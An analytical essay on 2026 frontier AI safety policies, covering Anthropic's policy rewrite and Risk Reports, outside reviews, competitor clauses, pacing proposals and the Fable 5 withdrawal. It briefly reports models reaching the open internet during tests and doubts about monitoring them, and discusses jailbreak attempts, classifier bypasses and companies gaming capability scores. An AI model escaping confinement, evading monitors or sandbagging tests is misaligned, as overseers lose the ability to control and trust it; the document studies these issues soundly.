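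Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed a law that would include testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He mentions a White House accord that had recommended similar evaluators across the industry. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants developers to slow down. If the political climate can change this much in nine months, it was a better reason to suspend the pause commitment than to delete it. Anthropic could have said what kind of law would bring the commitment back.

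As an example of a requirement that no company can meet alone, Anthropic cited RAND's security level 5, the standard for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls it "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the next step in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to level 4. Level 4 would certainly have been expensive, and Anthropic might not have reached it in time, but the example of level 5 does not show that level 4 was out of reach. It is also odd to drop a commitment to pause because some safeguards may be impossible to build, since the commitment was meant to apply when safeguards were missing.

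So the three reasons depend on a further argument, which Anthropic makes in the policy. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen".

This argument is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, and it could well be true. It assumes that competitors are less careful, that a pause would last long enough for Anthropic to lose its place among the leading developers, and that the world is safer with Anthropic in that place. The last assumption is very hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it.

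Williams and Freund also report an underrated argument. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have set Anthropic's work back by months, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. Now that it has less to lose by admitting this, it may be more honest about the danger. The Risk Reports offer some support for this argument.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

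Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, led development of version 3.0 and defended it in a blog post. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic did not describe the board's vote or the Trust's advice in its announcement.

The company says in its defence that it always meant the policy to be a "living document" and had already revised it several times. It replaced the commitment openly, before it might have had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. Williams and Freund quote Karnofsky calling the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version.

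Critics object to the word "implied". Some say that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was, and others that it was stronger than the company now suggests. The 2025 summary supports the critics, since its phrase "a public commitment not to train or deploy" is explicit. Williams and Freund, who are broadly sympathetic to the rewrite, agree that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

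Anthropic also gained from its reputation for caution. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If the commitment to pause was one of those practices, Anthropic had already received part of its benefit before withdrawing it.

Anthropic probably did not break the commitment by publishing version 3.0. It changed the text by a procedure that readers could have known about, and there is no public evidence that it was then training a model that the old text would have required it to stop training. But a commitment to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that situation was getting closer, so people who had relied on it were right to feel let down.

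Williams and Freund published their assessment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also stressed that Anthropic was "not lowering any of its existing mitigations". They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that the rewrite made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

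Their point about existing safeguards is a correct reading of the two policies, but it turned out to be less true of what Anthropic was doing.

### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlighted a disclosure that most of the press did not cover. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms that outside contractors use to rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The same fault prevented Anthropic from logging the traffic for review. Anthropic conceded that someone intending harm could probably have obtained access.

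The company then had one of its models search every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The low number of remaining conversations is reassuring, although it depends on how well the model recognised harmful requests.

The gap opened in the month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic was then arguing that it did not need to guard against sophisticated insiders, because the real danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. For the next eleven months, it allowed a large number of people to do that. The old policy permitted lighter protection for sufficiently trusted users, but required access controls and monitoring instead. The arrangement does not seem to have met those conditions, because Anthropic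 had not itself vetted the contractors who used the model, and the system kept no logs for review. If so, this was a more concrete departure from the earlier policy than rewriting it. Neither Anthropic's critics nor its defenders could have known about it when they were arguing about version 3.0 in February and March.

Anthropic disclosed this publicly, which counts in favour of the new system. The policy now requires each report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on itself.

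Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, which was more capable than any model it had released and which it planned to keep for internal use. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company was less confident than before about automated research, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

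The argument about misalignment in the August report shows how much such documents rely on judgement. Mowshowitz goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each part, the risk is the chance that the problem exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. To use invented numbers, if a problem has a 10% chance of existing and safeguards would miss 20% of the harm, the remaining risk is 2% of the full harm. If the safeguards actually miss 80%, the remaining risk is 8%.

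The multiplication is sound, but nobody can measure these quantities well. Much also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are bad at acting covertly, for example at reasoning without writing their thoughts down. Anthropic acknowledges that if that claim is wrong, many of its others are too. Mowshowitz doubts that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, and points out that Anthropic discovered only in a later review that its models had reached the open internet during some tests.

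Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but came to admire their candour. He also found that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection in one place and ignores it in its conclusions. Both observations seem fair, since a company writing about itself can report the facts honestly and still draw conclusions that are too generous.

### What the outside reviewers found

Anthropic published a pilot risk report before it rewrote the policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its deployed models would autonomously contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky was a co-author. The research group METR reviewed that report and later an unredacted version of the sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

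In the most instructive review, published in May 2026, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in the first full Risk Report, from February. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

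METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence. Its own tests, and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field, indicated that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

Someone who relied only on the February report would therefore have reached the right conclusion from a weak argument. This is a good reason for outside review even when a developer is honest. It also matters for the next report, because the same argument could lead to a false conclusion once models improve.

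The reviewers' independence has varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The company could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions.

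For a later investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company gave METR much more information: internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR could state its overall conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. As a result, outsiders have to trust METR where they used to have to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has no commercial interest in selling Claude.

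All these reviews went beyond what the policy required. When Mowshowitz wrote about the August report, the Trust had not yet used its power to request a review.

### A threshold that kept moving

METR's later work dealt with the threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether outside review is required and whether Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay can apply. Anthropic has defined this threshold three times since February 2026.

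In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In April, Anthropic said it meant doubling progress.

There are two ways to cross the threshold under the July definition. The first is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to run at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined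 ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years' progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect self-reinforcing AI progress. This makes some sense, but it meant that AI could be doing much of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

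In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's wider investigation, which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed".

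METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the true figure could be above or below double. This is the same kind of ambiguity that arose in biology. In 2025 Anthropic responded to such uncertainty by acting as though the model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz expects developers to behave sensibly when a model is obviously dangerous, but to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz would prefer them to honour it anyway and accept some downside, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why the rule should not apply.

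In mid-November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written summary in Swedish. If Anthropic has accepted that a model crossed the research threshold, outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is no longer optional. Anthropic would have to show the reviewers everything except what the law or its legal rights require it to withhold, and let them publish their disagreements.

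## Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

Until February 2026, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025, when it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The idea is that a restriction does little good if people can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. But the company that wants to loosen its restriction also decides whether a competitor has met the condition for doing so.

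### The conditions in OpenAI's clause

The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three fields OpenAI tracks "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much its own safeguards can help. It may then relax its own requirements in that field, subject to several conditions.

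OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the competitor has really done this, which means finding out what the other model can do and how well the competitor protects it. The level of protection is hard to establish from outside, and the framework gives no method for doing so.

OpenAI must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", though it doesn't define "meaningfully". This is the most important condition, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't justify a change by OpenAI that would add to the danger.

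OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, so journalists shouldn't have to discover it, as they did when the company deleted its ban on military use. Finally, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. If the competitor improved its safeguards, OpenAI would presumably have to strengthen its own again to stay ahead.

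Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. This is part of the ordinary review, and the clause's conditions do not apply to it. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already on the market, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered them. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact it.

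There seems to be no well-known case of a company publicly invoking a clause like this. In the most prominent decision under OpenAI's framework, the company required stronger safeguards for Astra. But because of the baseline-risk review, the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that competitors' releases have had no influence. The clause may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

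### What else changed in April 2025

The same revision introduced five tests for deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the list because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. Persuasion is harder to measure than hacking, but a test for sudden or irreversible harm will tend to miss influence that builds up slowly over millions of conversations. Google DeepMind's framework, by contrast, covers "harmful manipulation", according to METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

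OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of "research categories", which it studies but tracks less closely. It argued that building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material, and that it could not study the subject fully without classified information. It put a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help in the same group. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" danger levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work, and gave safety drills a lower priority.

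Other changes were stricter. OpenAI introduced separate reports on a model's abilities and on its safeguards, and said it would measure how well each safeguard worked. Previously it had rerun its tests for dangerous abilities on the model with its safeguards in place, a method it now called flawed.

### Competitors in other companies' thresholds

A company's definition of danger can make its safeguards depend on competitors, even without a clause about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's thresholds, which depend on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This could mean that people could not carry out the attack without AI, or that they could not do so with anyone else's AI. On the second reading, Meta could argue that its model had crossed no threshold because a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, and it would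 not have to lower a safeguard or announce a change.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed comparisons for some of their thresholds. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives an amateur with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a "baseline without generative AI". A model that gives enough help therefore crosses the threshold even if many competing models give as much. The company may still relax its safeguards, but it first has to admit that the model is dangerous.

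xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company that only may use its thresholds has little need of an exception for competitors.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, which attackers could misuse. Each company can keep a strict safeguard or loosen it. The table gives invented figures for each company's quarterly profit and the harm to the public.

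| | A's profit | B's profit | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay strict | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Only B loosens | 2 | 9 | Up to 20 |
| Both loosen | 4 | 4 | 20 |

If A thinks only about this quarter's profit, it does better by loosening its safeguards, whatever B does. It earns 9 instead of 6 if B is strict, and 4 instead of 2 if B is loose. B is in the same position, so both loosen and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by staying strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies. In practice, strict safeguards can add substantial overhead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

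If B has already loosened, and attackers can get everything they want from B's model, the harm is 20 whatever A does. By staying strict, A gives up 2 units of profit and protects nobody. A competitor clause would let A loosen too and keep that profit.

But B's model may cause only part of the possible harm, perhaps because B bans some abusers. If B alone causes 10 units of harm, A would add another 10 by loosening and gain 2 units of profit. More generally, if B has already caused a share *s* of the possible harm, A would add 20 × (1 − *s*). Even if A treats a unit of public harm as no worse than a unit of lost profit, it should loosen only if the added harm is below 2, which requires *s* to be above 90%.

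The share could be that high if B has published the weights of an equally capable model, since anyone can then download it. OpenAI had roughly this argument for releasing GPT-2 once other groups had replicated it. The share is probably lower if B runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch users and close accounts, or if B's model is less capable.

The safeguard's purpose also matters. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so B's carelessness can make A's filters useless. But a safeguard that stops A's model from causing harm on its own still works however B's model behaves. If each of two unguarded models independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 10% for one alone. OpenAI's clause covers both kinds of safeguard, but the argument about pointless sacrifice hardly applies to the second.

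A clause can even discourage B from loosening. Suppose A loosens its own restrictions one quarter after B does. Over three quarters B earns 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, less than the 18 it would have earned if both had stayed strict. If A had promised to stay strict whatever happened, B would have earned 27 by loosening. The threat works less well on a company that expects the race to end soon, because over two quarters B earns 13 by loosening and only 12 if both stay strict.

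All this assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. Suppose instead that companies A and B both start with safeguards that deserve 10 out of 10, but each rates the other's 2 points too low because it knows its own protections in detail and its competitor's only from public documents. Each wants to stay 1 point ahead, as OpenAI's clause would allow. A thinks B is at 8 and drops to 9. B thinks A is at 7 and drops to 8. A then thinks B is at 6 and drops to 7. Both keep loosening their safeguards, each believing it is the more careful company, although neither would have loosened them if its ratings had been accurate.

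OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to interrupt this, but a company could decide each time that one more point makes no meaningful difference.

### Whether such clauses are a good idea

The best argument for a competitor clause is that it is realistic. A company that has promised to keep its safeguards indefinitely, even as careless competitors take its customers, will probably break the promise or rewrite it, as Anthropic did with version 3.0. With a clause, the public at least knows in advance the conditions under which the company may lower its safeguards. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response to a competitor and told nobody, critics could cite the commitment it had broken.

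The main argument against making safeguards depend on competitors is that OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor's model is dangerous, whether that model's safeguards are comparable and how much risk a change would add. The competitor can reason in the same way and cite OpenAI. Each company would then blame the other, and outsiders would not have access to most of the evidence.

Leading companies disagree about which safeguards are adequate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If two developers can differ this much about their own models, "comparable safeguards" will be hard to judge fairly. The episode also shows that a developer will sometimes hold back when its closest competitor does not.

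Competition can also push safety standards up, which Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In the example, if a reputation for care were worth 3 units to A, A would earn 5 by staying strict while B was loose, and only 4 by loosening. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is not strong evidence, because he is describing his own company's influence, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real".

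A clause like OpenAI's seems reasonable when anyone can download an equally dangerous model. It is much harder to defend when the competitor still controls access to its model, or when the safeguard protects against the developer's own model. OpenAI could have written the clause to exclude those two cases.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

If companies loosen safeguards because they cannot trust each other to be careful, they could try to restrain themselves together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to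 develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party. Nolan also reported that experts think the companies need neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that everyone is following them. In the two-company example, such verification would prevent the loosening that happens when A and B underrate each other.

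The statement drew unusually senior support, including from Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who all signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. A GitHub user copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

A day later, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the total at 1,224 signatures and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. He also quoted a rough calculation that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. xAI was missing, which matters because a single well-funded company outside an agreement could put the others back in the prisoner's dilemma.

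The number of signatories overstates how much they agreed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because planning is better than panicking in a crisis. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is one reason to involve a government.

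Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was much too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the security failures of that summer or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was right, because people who disagreed about the danger could still support preparing for it.

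The letter correctly identified what was missing but offered no means of providing it. There are also large obstacles. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. American companies and policymakers also feared that slowing down would let China take the lead, since Chinese developers publish the weights of increasingly capable models.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

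Four months later, on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the two principles. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. They would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

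Common thresholds would remove much of the reason for a competitor clause, because no company could gain an advantage by skipping the safeguards. OpenAI says it acted alone when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". That put it in the position of the company earning 2 in the example.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The company calls this score its "closest approximation of model IQ". A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

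Perplexity is a questionable basis for a limit, although a single number would make agreement easier. Companies would have to test their models on the same text and make sure no model had seen it in training. Two models with the same perplexity can differ in how dangerous they are, because later training and access to tools also affect what a model can do. Under a limit on capability, a company would also benefit from a bad score, so somebody would have to check that it wasn't getting one deliberately.

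OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, since most other safeguards are hard to check without monitoring. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI does not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI also says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, without saying who would make that decision or how.

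Because the agreement has no checks or penalties, it leaves B's incentives unchanged. In the example, B gains 3 units in the first quarter by loosening while A stays strict. A penalty that B was certain to pay would have to be more than 3 units to outweigh that gain. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 6.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be fair if each developer judged its own safeguards, but a movable limit can still stop a company if someone else decides when it moves.

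Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published the same day, criticised a similar scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover compared this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. He added that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements. He warned that, under heavy pressure to let development continue, they might approve dangerous work.

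OpenAI could partly answer the first objection by setting the thresholds well below the danger point. The second is harder to answer. If nobody knows what a convincing demonstration looks like, "sufficient safeguards" will mean whatever the assessors can be persuaded to accept. The proposal would then work only if the assessors were willing to refuse and their refusal had legal force. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government measures that change companies' incentives and help with monitoring, and promises concrete proposals on pacing.

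## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: restricted, opened, withdrawn and restored

Any shared limit on AI needs an enforcer outside the companies, and in June 2026 the US government briefly acted as one. Since April, Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic took it offline for all customers until 1 July. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers.

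### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could also write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), and it mostly worked without human help.

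Anthropic gave access to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before other developers had comparable models.

The evidence for this restriction was unusually easy to check. Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later let outsiders confirm it had not changed the details.

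Anthropic also said that before a wider release, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a less capable model first. It began with Claude Opus 4.7, according to a company post that techyes quotes. The condition was sensible, but Anthropic did not say how often the safeguards would have to work.

### What had changed by June

The danger had not fallen by June, because Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was about as capable or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but it has classifiers that flag requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards, went only to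 the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Anthropic justified the release by saying its safeguards were "now robust enough". A week earlier, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it had written that it needed safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how far the company had moved since April.

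The two statements can be reconciled. On 2 June, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. A week later, it released safeguards that it considered strong but knew to be imprecise. They blocked many harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. In the month before launch, Anthropic had also doubled the staff working on the problem. But the launch post does not mention the earlier statement, so readers had to reconcile the two themselves.

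Anthropic published a good deal of test evidence. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. An outside partner also tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests, and the model did not comply with any of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known tricks.

The most worrying result came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic released the model without finding out whether a longer attempt would succeed. It argued that nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, but that it could make them so slow and expensive to develop that it would catch attackers first. To help with this, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days.

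Anthropic had reasons to hurry. It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and it had filed to list its shares on the stock market. It acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner.

### The order of 12 June

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about Fable 5 but added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern.

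At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the requirement also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

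Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported that officials feared the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia would use the models for cyberattacks. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that they also believed the way round the safeguards gave Fable 5 users the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. If the officials were right, anyone with an account could have used an ability Anthropic had meant for about 200 vetted organisations, and that would have justified acting within hours.

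The officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and unwilling to deal with the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. People close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything and that the first call gave no details to act on. They also said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and had heard no objection.

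Trust between officials and Anthropic had broken down before Amazon's report. Apart from the Pentagon dispute, officials were unhappy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

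### How serious Amazon's finding was

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. In a fuller account on 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

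The company then tested whether eight other models could write the same demonstration. All of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report and could choose whom to show it to.

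To explain the episode, Anthropic said that it deliberately blocks more than it needs to. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a classifier rates requests from 0 for harmless to 100 for an obvious attack, and that danger begins at 70. A cautious developer might block everything above 40. If someone then gets a request rated 50 past the classifier, the safeguard has failed, but the user has gained nothing dangerous. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell in this margin between what it blocks and what is dangerous.

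That explanation fits the comparison with other models. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, while officials were worried about what a determined attacker might get beyond that. Anthropic's other tests address that worry better, though the British institute's partial success leaves some doubt. The press accounts give no example of Fable 5 carrying out an attack that a weaker model could not. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case on the finding itself.

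The government could still have been right to ask for a short withdrawal, which needs less proof than a release, as with the flattering GPT-4o update. But the order went well beyond that by also removing Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it to defend important systems, although Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. The order also restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian security engineer was locked out.

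### What Anthropic changed before the models returned

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get round. Many security experts think no developer can currently build those, and the government eventually accepted weaker safeguards.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

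The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says is over 99% effective at blocking the technique Amazon reported. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

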